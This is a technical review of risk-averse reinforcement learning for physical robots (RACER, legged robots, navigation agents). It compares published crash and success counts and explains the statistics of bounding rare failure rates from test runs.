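A physical robot's wheels slip at random, and it also reaches speeds and slopes for which it has little data. Stachowicz and Levine (2024) argue in *RACER* that risk aversion has to cover the uncertainty that comes from limited data (epistemic uncertainty) as well as chance. They focus on robots that learn in the real world, where a crash can damage the machine and someone has to reset it.

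Stachowicz and Levine attribute catastrophic failures during learning more to the robot's unfamiliarity with the states it reaches than to aleatoric uncertainty. Early in training, the robot keeps reaching states whose value its critic cannot yet predict well. Late in training, the policy has almost stopped changing, so the robot keeps returning to familiar states and most of the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

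For the same reason, a bigger crash penalty has limited effect. Stachowicz and Levine accept that raising the penalty makes an agent more careful about random hazards. But if a critic assigns zero probability to a crash, the crash has no effect on the policy, whatever the penalty. They conclude that the risk measure has to apply to a distribution of returns that includes the critic's uncertainty.

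### Several critics in one

RACER (Risk-sensitive Actor Critic with Epistemic Robustness) trains several distributional critics independently, starting from different random parameters. Each outputs probabilities for a fixed set of possible returns, like a histogram, so it can represent crashes as a small separate peak. The critics tend to make similar predictions where they have data and different ones where they do not. RACER averages the histograms into one mixture and trains the actor to maximise the mean of the worst tenth of returns in this mixture.

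It matters that the averaging comes first. Suppose four out of five critics predict a return of exactly 10, while the fifth predicts a 30% chance of a rollover that returns −100. The mixture then gives the rollover a probability of 6%, so

$$\text{mean} = 0.94 \times 10 - 0.06 \times 100 = 3.4, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} = \frac{0.06 \times (-100) + 0.04 \times 10}{0.1} = -56.$$

Computing CVaR separately for each critic and then averaging would give −12. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the mixture's CVaR is never higher than this average, because in the formula with $y$ each critic alone can use its own best cut-off, while the mixture has to use one cut-off for all of them. They also prove that the gap is at most the average distance between the mixture's tail and the tails of the individual critics. Disagreement about the worst outcomes can therefore lower an action's score even if each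 critic's prediction is certain.

The effect is much weaker when no critic assigns the failure a high probability. If the fifth critic assigned the rollover a 1% chance instead of 30%, the mixture's CVaR would be 7.8, the same as the average of the separate values. Like 1R2R's models, critics trained only on safe runs may all predict safety.

In addition to using disagreement, RACER therefore trains each critic to predict a wider spread of returns for actions outside the current limits and a narrower spread for recorded actions. CVaR then gives the unfamiliar actions low scores because their predicted returns are more spread out, whereas CODAC lowers the predicted returns themselves.

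### Speed limits that widen

The third part of RACER is a range of allowed speeds that starts narrow. If the current limits are $v^-$ and $v^+$, the actor's requested speed $a$ becomes

$$\mu + \eta \tanh\!\left(\frac{a - \mu}{\eta}\right), \qquad \mu = \frac{v^+ + v^-}{2}, \quad \eta = \frac{v^+ - v^-}{2}.$$

With limits of 0 and 2 m/s, a requested speed of 1.2 m/s becomes 1.197 m/s, and a requested speed of 5 m/s becomes just under 2 m/s. Because the function that limits the speed is smooth, RACER can adjust the upper limit $v^+$ by gradient steps, using the same objective as the actor. As long as the critics' predictions for faster driving vary widely, raising the limit would lower the mean of the worst tenth of those predictions, so the limit stays where it is. As the car collects data near the limit, the predictions vary less and the limit rises.

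This only works if the designer knows in advance which actions are cautious, which Stachowicz and Levine list as a limitation. They point out that a safe "do-nothing" policy is often easy to find, such as driving slowly for a car. A fixed-wing aircraft has no equivalent, because it stalls if it flies too slowly.

### Fewer crashes while learning to drive

Stachowicz and Levine tested RACER on a tenth-scale car that learned to drive around an outdoor figure-eight course. The reward was the car's speed towards the next checkpoint. The baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard risk-neutral method that also rewards some randomness in the policy's actions.

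RACER had 2 failures during training and SAC had 4. Above 2 m/s, where a crash is more likely to damage the car, RACER had none and SAC had 2. RACER also finished with the faster policy, averaging 3.32 m/s against 2.92. (The paper's introduction claims a reduction of more than half, but these counts show exactly half.)

The physical evidence therefore consists of six failures, with no repeated training runs reported. If both methods failed at the same underlying rate, six failures would split 4 to 2 or more unevenly about 69% of the time.

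The simulation results are much stronger. The table gives rollovers over 250,000 training steps and the average speed at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Flat ground: rollovers | Flat ground: speed (m/s) | Bumpy ground: rollovers | Bumpy ground: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| SAC with a limit on failures | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 |
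| SAC with a safety critic | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 |
| WCSAC | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without the epistemic part | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without widening speed limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

On flat ground, adding the epistemic part to RACER cut rollovers from 122 to 69, which supports including it. But RACER without that part already had 165 fewer rollovers than SAC, so about three quarters of the total reduction came from the rest of the method. WCSAC, which also targets CVaR but uses a Gaussian critic, trained unstably and learned to drive slowly, but it didn't roll over much less often.

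The comparison is a little unfair to safety critics because Stachowicz and Levine had to omit the first training stage of Srinivasan and colleagues' method, which they acknowledge may have made it less accurate.

They also examined one simulated rollover. Shortly before it, only one of the critics predicted a failure. The mixture's mean stayed high, but its CVaR dropped. In another run, the car began to tip and recovered by steering downhill, as expert off-road drivers do.

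RACER still rolled over about once every 3,600 steps on flat ground. Stachowicz and Levine claim fewer failures but do not guarantee safety, and they say that full-scale autonomous driving would need a true safety constraint. Their failure counts cover only the learning period. The experiments did not test a finished policy on a new road, where epistemic uncertainty would arise again.

### A walking robot with a risk setting

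Most work on legged robots trains in simulation and then transfers the policy to hardware. Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, that takes its risk setting $\beta$ as an input. An operator can therefore make the robot more cautious or bolder while it walks. They combined PPO with a critic that predicts quantiles, then reweighted the quantiles with the Wang metric, which comes from insurance. It gives the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes a total weight of

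$$g_\beta(\tau) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) + \beta\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At $\beta = 1.5$, their most cautious training setting, the worst tenth of outcomes gets 59% of the weight and the best tenth gets 0.3%. Unlike CVaR, the metric never ignores an outcome completely. They also tried CVaR, but it performed worse. They suspect that discarding the better outcomes made training less stable.

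In simulation, more cautious settings led to fewer episodes ending early but made the robot follow its speed command less accurately, though each version of the method was trained only once. On a simulated obstacle course, the cautious robot came down 25 cm steps safely on every attempt, while the risk-seeking one usually fell. However, the cautious robot did not climb a 55 cm barrier that the risk-seeking one usually got over.

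On the real ANYmal, Schneider and colleagues commanded the robot to walk up a step at 1.2 m/s. They counted a refusal when it did not try and a failure when it tried but did not get up. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Setting | 27 cm: refused | 27 cm: failed | 27 cm: climbed | 41 cm: refused | 41 cm: failed | 41 cm: climbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
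| Risk-neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

(The text of the paper gives the numbers of tries the other way round, with 8 on the higher step and 7 on the lower one.)

None of the policies could climb the 41 cm step, so standing still was the right choice, and the risk-averse policy mostly did that. On the 27 cm step, it failed in four of six attempts, while the risk-seeking policy failed in three of eight. Risk-seeking behaviour may be safer on a step that the robot can climb, since a hesitant attempt can leave it halfway up. The trial shows that the risk setting still changes behaviour on hardware, but it is weak evidence about accidents because a failure here could be anything from a harmless stumble to a fall.

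### Loads and drops outside the training range

Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, tested whether risk-averse training helps when the robot's body changes. They trained a simulated Aliengo, a four-legged robot of about 21 kg, to maximise CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$. They varied the robot's mass by −0.5 to +1 kg during training, then tested it with either a ball of about 2 kg rolling in a container or an arm of about 4.5 kg added.

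The table shows the fraction of the full episode that the robot stayed upright when nothing pushed it. RMA (rapid motor adaptation) estimates hidden physical conditions from the robot's recent movements.

| Load and ground | PPO | PPO with more varied training | RMA | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling ball, flat | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Rolling ball, rough | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
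| Fixed arm, flat | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Fixed arm, rough | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Moving arm, flat | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Moving arm, rough | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The risk-averse policy lasted longest in every test, but on rough ground it still fell well before the end of the test. When the robot walked off a platform, the policy's advantage also shrank quickly as the platform got higher. From 40 cm, it landed successfully 93% of the time, compared with 44% for RMA, the next-best policy. From 45 cm, the rates were 31% and 21%.

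It is unclear why the method works. Shi and colleagues added rare penalties to the reward, such as a loss of 100 points with probability 0.0001 at each step on which the robot rolls sideways by more than 1 radian. They expected these penalties to have a large effect on the worst outcomes, but at $\alpha = 0.5$, CVaR can at most double the weight of any outcome. This penalty therefore reduces the objective by at most 0.02 points per risky step, while following the speed command earns up to 5 points per step. The improvement more likely comes from the falls and pushes that already occur in training, or from the distributional critic itself. The load tests did not include a version with the same critic and $\alpha = 1$, which would help separate these explanations.

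Shi and colleagues also ran the policy on a real Aliengo. They show it recovering from a push and from a missed step, but give no counts of successes or failures.

*Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Zhang and Chen, 2020) found that risk-averse policies were more robust to actuator noise on standard simulated tasks, according to Choi and colleagues, whose later work on a wheeled robot is described below.

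### From changed simulations to real ground

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tested the same policies in changed simulations and on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Their method uses PPO and a Lagrange multiplier to maximise the mean return subject to a minimum CVaR. The minimum follows the current policy's value at risk, which CVaR can never exceed, so the policy can almost never meet the constraint. The multiplier therefore probably spends much of training near its cap, which would amount to maximising the mean plus a fixed multiple of CVaR.

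They trained on flat simulated ground at five risk levels, with ten training runs each, and then changed the conditions in eight ways:

| Change in the simulation | Policy with the best results |
|---|---|
| Drifting noise in the speed readings | α = 0.05 |
| Commands delayed by 0.05 seconds | α = 0.05 |
| Rough ground; random pushes | smaller α generally better |
| Lower friction; out-of-date sensor readings | α = 0.25 |
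| Joint gains changed; 20-degree slope | PPO |

With drifting noise or delayed commands, the $\alpha = 0.05$ policy had nearly twice the mean return and CVaR of PPO. Zeng and Dixit describe the last two changes as the closest to the training conditions, which fits the idea that caution helps most when conditions differ greatly from training. However, their friction results show that the most cautious policy is not always the best.

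Tests on the real Go2 compared two of the risk-averse policies with PPO. The robot walked on flat ground, over a ramp, and across turf with 11 cm soft cones hidden underneath. On the turf, success meant staying upright and following commands for 80 seconds.

| Ground | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ramp | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Turf with hidden cones | 85% | 60% | 55% |

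Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy on each kind of ground, but 15 trials cannot give success rates of 55%, 70% or 85%. All the reported percentages would fit 20 trials, which would mean that PPO succeeded on the ramp 6 times and the $\alpha = 0.25$ policy 14 times. Either way, this is some of the clearest hardware evidence for a risk-averse objective, since PPO lost its balance after unexpected contacts.

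The kind of failure also matters, because an owner worried about damage would much prefer a robot that gets stuck at the bottom of a ramp to one that topples over on the way down. The $\alpha = 0.05$ policy took short steps and could not climb the ramp in 30% of trials, which account for two thirds of its failures there.

PPO did best on the simulated slope but worst on the real ramp. The simulation measured total reward, which a fast gait can raise despite some falls, whereas the hardware trial counted successes. The real ramp also involved disturbances that the simulated slope lacked.

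Zeng and Dixit also let the robot choose its own risk level by trying the three policies and increasingly favouring the one with the highest reward. On the ramp, the robot settled on $\alpha = 0.25$ within about two minutes. On the turf, it ruled out $\alpha = 0.05$, the policy with the highest success rate, because that policy earned the least reward per second. They list this as a limitation. Choosing a risk-averse policy by its average reward brings back the original problem, since it can discard the caution that training produced.

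### Training more often on dangerous ground

The largest hardware trials come from the robot maker ANYbotics, which uses CVaR to choose the training conditions and trains the policy with ordinary PPO, leaving its objective unchanged. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) train a separate critic to predict the distribution of future safety cost, which rises when the robot tilts too far, folds its legs too close to its body, or hits something with its thighs or lower legs. The algorithm averages roughly the worst 6% of the predicted costs along each run, then gives more training time to the kinds of terrain and disturbance with the highest averages.

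The critic's scores identified dangerous moments fairly well. In the highest-scoring 10% of simulated states, collisions within the next two seconds were 6.9 times as frequent as they were overall.

Ovinnikov and colleagues then had a real ANYmal-D walk over a 25 cm step. They trained three policies with each method, and each policy made 100 crossings. The robot hit its shank in about 32 of 300 crossings with the new method, 77 with the standard curriculum, and 87 with a curriculum that favours terrain where the robot is improving fastest. The new method did best in all three sets of training runs.

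Another ANYmal robot made 50 trips up and down a staircase with each of two policies. With the standard policy, the robot had shank collisions on 33 trips and got stuck once. With the new policy, it completed every trip without a shank collision, at almost the same speed as with the standard policy.

The trials are strong evidence that the method reduces shank collisions. But these collisions were frequent to begin with, and most did not stop the robot from finishing, so the trials provide little evidence about whether the method prevents rare falls.

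The results also depend on what the designers counted as unsafe. On the single step, the robot scuffed its feet 29 times per 100 crossings with the new method, twice as often as with the curriculum that favours fast improvement. The safety cost did not count foot contacts, and Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest that the method shifted contact from the shanks to the feet.

It is less clear that focusing on the tail was necessary. In simulation, ranking conditions by the worst predicted costs gave a success rate of 93.1%, and ranking them by the average predicted cost gave 90.4%. The tail version did better in five of six training runs, but Ovinnikov and colleagues consider the variation between runs too large to attribute the improvement to the tail alone. The hardware trials did not include the average version. Much of the benefit may come from practising more often in dangerous conditions,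 as in CeSoR's tests with the braking car.

### Wheeled robots, boats and drones

Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, compared risk-averse agents with SAC on a wheeled robot. In simulation, they also compared risk aversion with a larger penalty for collisions. These are average collisions over 500 episodes in which the robot could see only ahead:

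| Agent | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|
| SAC | 1.76 |
| Risk-neutral, trained with varying collision penalties, penalty of 10 | 1.60 |
| The same agent, penalty of 20 | 1.58 |
| Distributional critic, α = 1 | 1.15 |
| Distributional critic, α = 0.5 | 0.59 |

Doubling the penalty hardly helped here, although it cut collisions from 1.23 to 0.81 with a sparser sensor that covered all directions. The last two rows come from a single trained agent that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so comparing them isolates the effect of the risk setting better than a comparison with SAC does. By that measure, about half of the improvement over SAC came from risk aversion.

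In the physical trial, each agent drove a 53.7-metre office course once in each direction. SAC had five collisions in its two runs. The eight risk-averse agents had two minor collisions in 16 runs, both at less cautious settings. One of the most cautious agents was the slowest, taking 141 and 128 seconds against SAC's 115 and 111. The difference in collisions is large, but all five of SAC's came from a single trained policy. Choi and colleagues did not test a risk-neutral distributional agent ($\alpha = 1$) on the real course, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from risk aversion.

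More caution can also cause collisions. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, simulated a boat that had to avoid obstacles in currents it could not sense. A distributional agent learned to maximise its mean return, and the CVaR level applied only when it chose actions in the tests. In the easiest setting, it reached the goal in 93% of runs at $\alpha = 1$ but only 31% at $\alpha = 0.25$. With their own training method, collisions rose from 4% to 88%. (They count leaving the permitted area as a collision.)

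One likely reason is that the critic had learned to predict outcomes when later actions maximise the mean, so its predictions no longer applied once every action followed a different rule. The boat's successful trips at $\alpha = 0.25$ also took more than twice as long, which gave the currents more time to push it off course.

A much milder form of caution worked better. It scores each action under the worst small change to the weights of its predicted quantiles, which is equivalent to using entropic value at risk at $\alpha \approx 0.995$. In the hardest setting, the boat collided in 20 of 150 runs with this rule and in 27 with the plain mean. The difference is small, and Zhang, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only in simulation.

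Other designs adjust the level of caution during the trip. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review, describes a method that lets a tiny drone with simple laser rangefinders fly fast in open space and cautiously in clutter. The review reports that this method succeeds more often than fixed levels of caution. When Zhang, Chang and colleagues reran it in an indoor drone simulation, it succeeded in 69% of runs, compared with 70% for the best fixed level, and had almost the same collision rate. A fixed level can therefore do as well if someone has already found the right one.

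*Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) trains a drone using a risk map. In simulated corridors with obstacles moving at 1 to 5 m/s, removing the map's training signal led to aggressive flight and near-collisions. The drone also flew through real clutter, which shows that the policy can transfer from simulation. Showing that the risk map makes real flights safer would require comparing crash rates on hardware with and without it.

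Robots that handle objects add another difficulty, because they often have to rely on camera images. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) use exact information from the simulator to train a risk-averse policy for the Toyota HSR, a wheeled robot with an arm. They then train a second policy to imitate the first from depth images. They tested navigation in 32 new simulated environments, with 25 runs in each, and report that the imitating policies kept the better worst-case performance of the policies they learned from. But the researchers could not train a CVaR policy to pick up a cube, and only the Wang metric produced a working risk-averse policy for that task.

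## How many test runs a claim about rare failures needs

A robot that makes 50 trips on a staircase without a collision, as one of ANYbotics' robots did, may still collide on one trip in 20. Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent. It then gets through $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

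$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. After 20, it could be as high as 14% (the approximation is slightly too high for such small tests). To show that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 runs, an engineer needs about 30,000 runs with no failures, or 47,000 with one. A policy that fails once in 10,000 runs on average will pass a 100-run test 99% of the time.

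The rule assumes that nobody used the same tests to choose the policy. If each of ten policies fails in 3% of runs, about five of them will complete a 20-episode test without failing, and an engineer who keeps one of those five has learned very little about how often it fails. Armengol Urpí and colleagues avoided this problem by running 100 new episodes for each chosen policy.

The same arithmetic applies to a robot that estimates risk from its own experience. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a simulated car can take a direct route through twelve hazard cells, each with a 0.012 probability of a crash, or a longer detour. The direct route ends in a crash 13.5% of the time but has a slightly higher mean return, 169 against 164. After 17 observations of a hazard cell, there is still an 81% chance of having seen no crash. A risk-averse agent that trusted the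 observed crash frequencies drove into the hazard when it had little data there. The paper's agent allows for every crash probability that the data leave plausible, and it was the only one that stayed safe however little data it had. Even after 10,000 observations of each safe cell, the worst-case crash probability for the 136-step detour was 2.5%, because a small possible risk at each step adds up.

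### Comparing two failure rates

Showing that one policy fails less often than another takes far more runs than using a failure-free record to show that a single policy's failure rate is low. If risk-averse training halves a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a standard test at the 5% level needs about 470,000 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those runs would produce about 47 failures without risk-averse training and 24 with it. Stachowicz and Levine recorded four failures of one policy and two of the other on the small car.

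Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. They point out that the company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that its car is worth deploying. By the $3/n$ rule, it would need 300 million miles without such an accident to be 95% confident.

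Waymo has driven almost that far. Its comparison with human drivers covers 271 million driverless miles, and Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes. Together, those numbers imply roughly 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. An independent study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 crashes, which is still plenty for a comparison. But an accident a hundred times as rare as Waymo's injury crashes would have happened only about twice in 271 million miles, too few to estimate a rate. (The comparison judges a whole driving service against people, so it is not evidence for or against risk-averse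 training.)

### Measuring the worst tenth

The mean of the worst tenth of episodes is an average of 10 numbers in a 100-episode test and two in a 20-episode test. Suppose a policy returns 10 points, except in one run in 1,000, when it returns −990. Its true CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0, but almost no 100-episode test gives an estimate close to that. In 90% of these tests, the failure does not occur and the estimate is 10. In most of the others, it occurs once and the estimate is −90.

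Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, give a confidence bound that makes this uncertainty explicit. They write it for costs. For returns that can never fall below $G_{\min}$, it becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) \;\ge\; \Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\,\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha-\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,G_{\min}, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

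with probability at least $1-\delta$. The hat marks the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha - \varepsilon$ of the test runs. The bound rests on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of returns is likely to be from the true one. In effect, it assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all runs are as bad as possible and that the tests happened to miss them. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $\alpha$, these imagined runs fill the whole tail, and the bound is just $G_{\min}$.

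Take a policy that returned 10 in all 1,000 test runs, in a task where the worst possible return is −100. At 95% confidence, $\varepsilon = \sqrt{2.996/2000} \approx 0.039$, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} \ge 0.613 \times 10 + 0.387 \times (-100) \approx -33.$$

This is very pessimistic for 1,000 identical results. The $3/n$ rule gives a much tighter bound, because it limits the share of runs that return less than 10 to 0.3%. Even if all of those runs returned −100, they would make up only 3% of the worst tenth, and CVaR would be about 6.7. The table compares the two approaches for other numbers of clean runs.

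| Runs, all returning 10 | Highest plausible failure rate | General bound on CVaR | Bound from counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | −100 | −100 |
| 100 | 3% | −100 | −22 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | −33 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | −3.5 | 9.7 |

The general bound is weaker because it allows for sampling error across the whole distribution, including the middle, where the error is largest. An engineer who can define a failure clearly should therefore count failures in addition to reporting CVaR.

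The general bound gives no information below 150 runs at $\alpha = 0.1$, or below about 15,000 at $\alpha = 0.01$. An older bound by Brown, for continuous distributions, becomes informative at about 2,000 runs when $\alpha = 0.01$. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) acknowledge in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* that Brown's bound is sometimes tighter than their own bounds, which Pariente and Indelman recover as a special case. All of these lower bounds on CVaR require a limit on how low the return can go. Normally distributed noise has no such limit, so none of them applies to the usual noisy-region tasks. Using them for a real machine again raises the problem of assigning a return to the worst accident.

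### Test episodes and training runs

Returns vary between episodes of one policy, and they also vary between policies that the same algorithm produces from different random seeds. If $k$ training runs each get $m$ test episodes, the standard error of the overall mean return is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_S^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{km}},$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the spread between trained policies and $\sigma_E$ is the spread between episodes of one policy. Extra test episodes shrink only the second term.

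In the speed-limit car example, the spread between trained policies differs greatly from the spread between single drives. Armengol Urpí and colleagues report a standard deviation of 8.3 points for the cautious policy, averaged over five seeds. That policy faces no random penalties, so the spread must come almost entirely from differences between the trained policies. For the full-throttle policy, they report 2.0 points, because every seed led to nearly the same driving. But single drives at full throttle have a standard deviation of about 35 points, so the 2.0 greatly understates the uncertainty of one trip.

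In the simulated-robot experiments, the error bars of Armengol Urpí and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Granados and Pacheco are all standard deviations across five or ten training runs. These error bars help to compare algorithms. On the half-cheetah with medium data, O-RAAC led its risk-neutral counterpart by 148 points in the worst tenth, and the standard error of that difference is about 22. With expert data, it led by 39 points with a standard error of about 145, so that lead could easily be chance. (The error bars for the recorded behaviour cover something else, since Armengol Urpí and colleagues obtained them by resampling the recordings.)

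Few seeds also make it hard to tell how often training goes wrong. By the same reasoning as for clean episodes, if five training runs all produce good policies, it is still plausible that up to 45% of runs would produce a bad one. With ten good runs, this falls to 26%. An owner who deploys one trained policy can test that policy directly, but has to test again after retraining it.

### Finding failures with fewer runs

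Most runs in an ordinary test start from situations that the policy handles easily. Importance sampling, which the CVaR algorithm CeSoR uses in training, draws difficult situations more often and reweights the results. If a starting condition $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in reality and $q(x)$ in the tests, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i,$$

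where $C_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot fails only when it starts on a slope, which happens in 1% of runs, and then only once in 100 attempts. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If half the tests start on a slope, about one test in 200 fails, and each failure counts as $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ of a failure. The estimate is correct on average, with far fewer runs.

Testers usually do not know where the slope is. Uesato and colleagues therefore train a network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, using data from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often. They tested this on a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing and a simulated racing car that has to avoid the walls. The typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, so ordinary testing needs over 300,000 episodes, more than the humanoid's entire training, for a 95% chance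 of seeing a fall.

| Number of episodes needed | Humanoid, ordinary tests | Humanoid, guided tests | Car, ordinary tests | Car, guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median agent) | 110,000 | 33 | 1,000 | 5 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 510,000 | 15,000 | 11,000 | 750 |

Finding one failure takes far fewer test runs than estimating the failure rate, because the estimate has to cover every kind of failure. Guided tests also helped to choose between policies. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 had no failures in ordinary tests, so those tests could not rank them. Using the guided estimate, they chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one ordinary tests would select.

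The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. If the network rates a dangerous condition as safe, the tests will rarely include it, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. This could be a particular problem for risk-averse policies, because training may remove the failures of earlier versions and leave the final policy with new ones, such as getting stuck halfway up a step.

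Splitting, which includes a method called subset simulation, breaks a rare failure into a chain of less rare stages. A tester could save the simulator's state whenever a robot leans past 10 degrees, restart many runs from those states, save the ones that reach 20 degrees, and continue until some fall. The failure rate is the product of the probabilities of the stages. With four stages of probability 0.1 each and 1,000 runs per stage, the estimate of a 1-in-10,000 failure rate has a standard error of about 19%. Ordinary testing would need roughly 280,000 runs for the same precision. (This calculation treats restarted runs as independent, which makes it somewhat optimistic.)

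Splitting needs a simulator that can restart from a saved state and a graded score that shows how close a run is to failure. Uesato and colleagues rejected splitting because their tests recorded only whether the agent failed. Head height, which defines a fall in their humanoid task, might have served as a score, but it may not drop until a fall is certain. Splitting also works poorly for failures that give no warning, such as a motor suddenly cutting out.

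Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to make the first one fail. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the second agent chooses disturbances at each step, and the simulator returns how likely they were and whether a failure occurred. The reward favours likely disturbances, so the search looks for the most probable route to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning discovered more likely failures than a tree search did, with less computation.

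In the best-known application, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) searched simulated aircraft encounters for failures of a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of possible collisions. It found several categories of near mid-air collision, and the results contributed to the system's certification case. The paper also compared ACAS X with its predecessor, using a differential version of the method that stress-tests one system relative to another. A tester could use that version to look for disturbances that topple the risk-averse policy but not its risk-neutral counterpart. However, stress testing does not estimate how often a system fails, and a search may find nothing only because it was poor.

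Formal guarantees based on sampled scenarios depend on the size of the sample. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) bases its guarantees for a simulated pole-balancing cart and a simulated ant on 1,000 scenarios, with an error probability of 0.001. At that level of confidence, 1,000 scenarios without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.7%.

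All of these methods assume that the simulator can produce the failure. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid search varies the robot's starting joint positions, so it cannot discover that the robot falls on a wet floor. An engineer who suspects that wet floors are a hazard can add them to the simulator. Evidence about hazards that nobody has thought of has to come from running the real machine, where the $3/n$ rule applies again.

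## What avoiding rare failures costs in average performance

A low failure rate means little without knowing how well the machine does its job, since a car that never leaves the garage would also complete its test runs without a crash. The difference in mean return between a cautious policy and a risk-neutral one is the obvious measure of the performance lost to safety, but it includes both the return that any safe policy would have to give up and the return lost because training went badly.

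### When safety has a price

The speed-limit car is simple enough to separate the two. Full throttle has a mean return of about 80, and the best drive within the limit returns 70. The cautious policy that Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained averaged 48. So

$$80 - 48 = \underbrace{(80 - 70)}_{\text{price of safety}} + \underbrace{(70 - 48)}_{\text{poor learning or excess margin}} = 10 + 22.$$

Giving up the first 10 points of average performance is worthwhile because it raises the mean of the worst tenth of runs from 16 to 70. The other 22 points are lost from both the overall mean and the worst-tenth mean, so the trained policy also fell short of its own risk-averse objective. A small safety margin would be enough to explain this shortfall, since a car that cruises 8% below the limit arrives two steps late and loses 20 points. Some of that margin might be worthwhile on a real vehicle with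 an unreliable speedometer, but nothing in this task can unexpectedly push the car over the limit.

The same split appears in a version of the guarded maze from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025). The short path has a safety cost of 2 without the guard and 20 with the guard, while the long path always has a safety cost of 4. The guard is present with probability 0.15, so the short path's safety cost averages 4.7, which is within the limit of 5, but it is 20 in the worst 5% of runs. A risk-averse agent should therefore take the long path and accept a lower reward.

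WCSAC, which limits the CVaR of cost, found the long path in six of ten training runs at that guard probability and in three of ten at 0.1. In the other runs it took neither path and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues think the agent overestimated the cost of the long path and so explored too cautiously.

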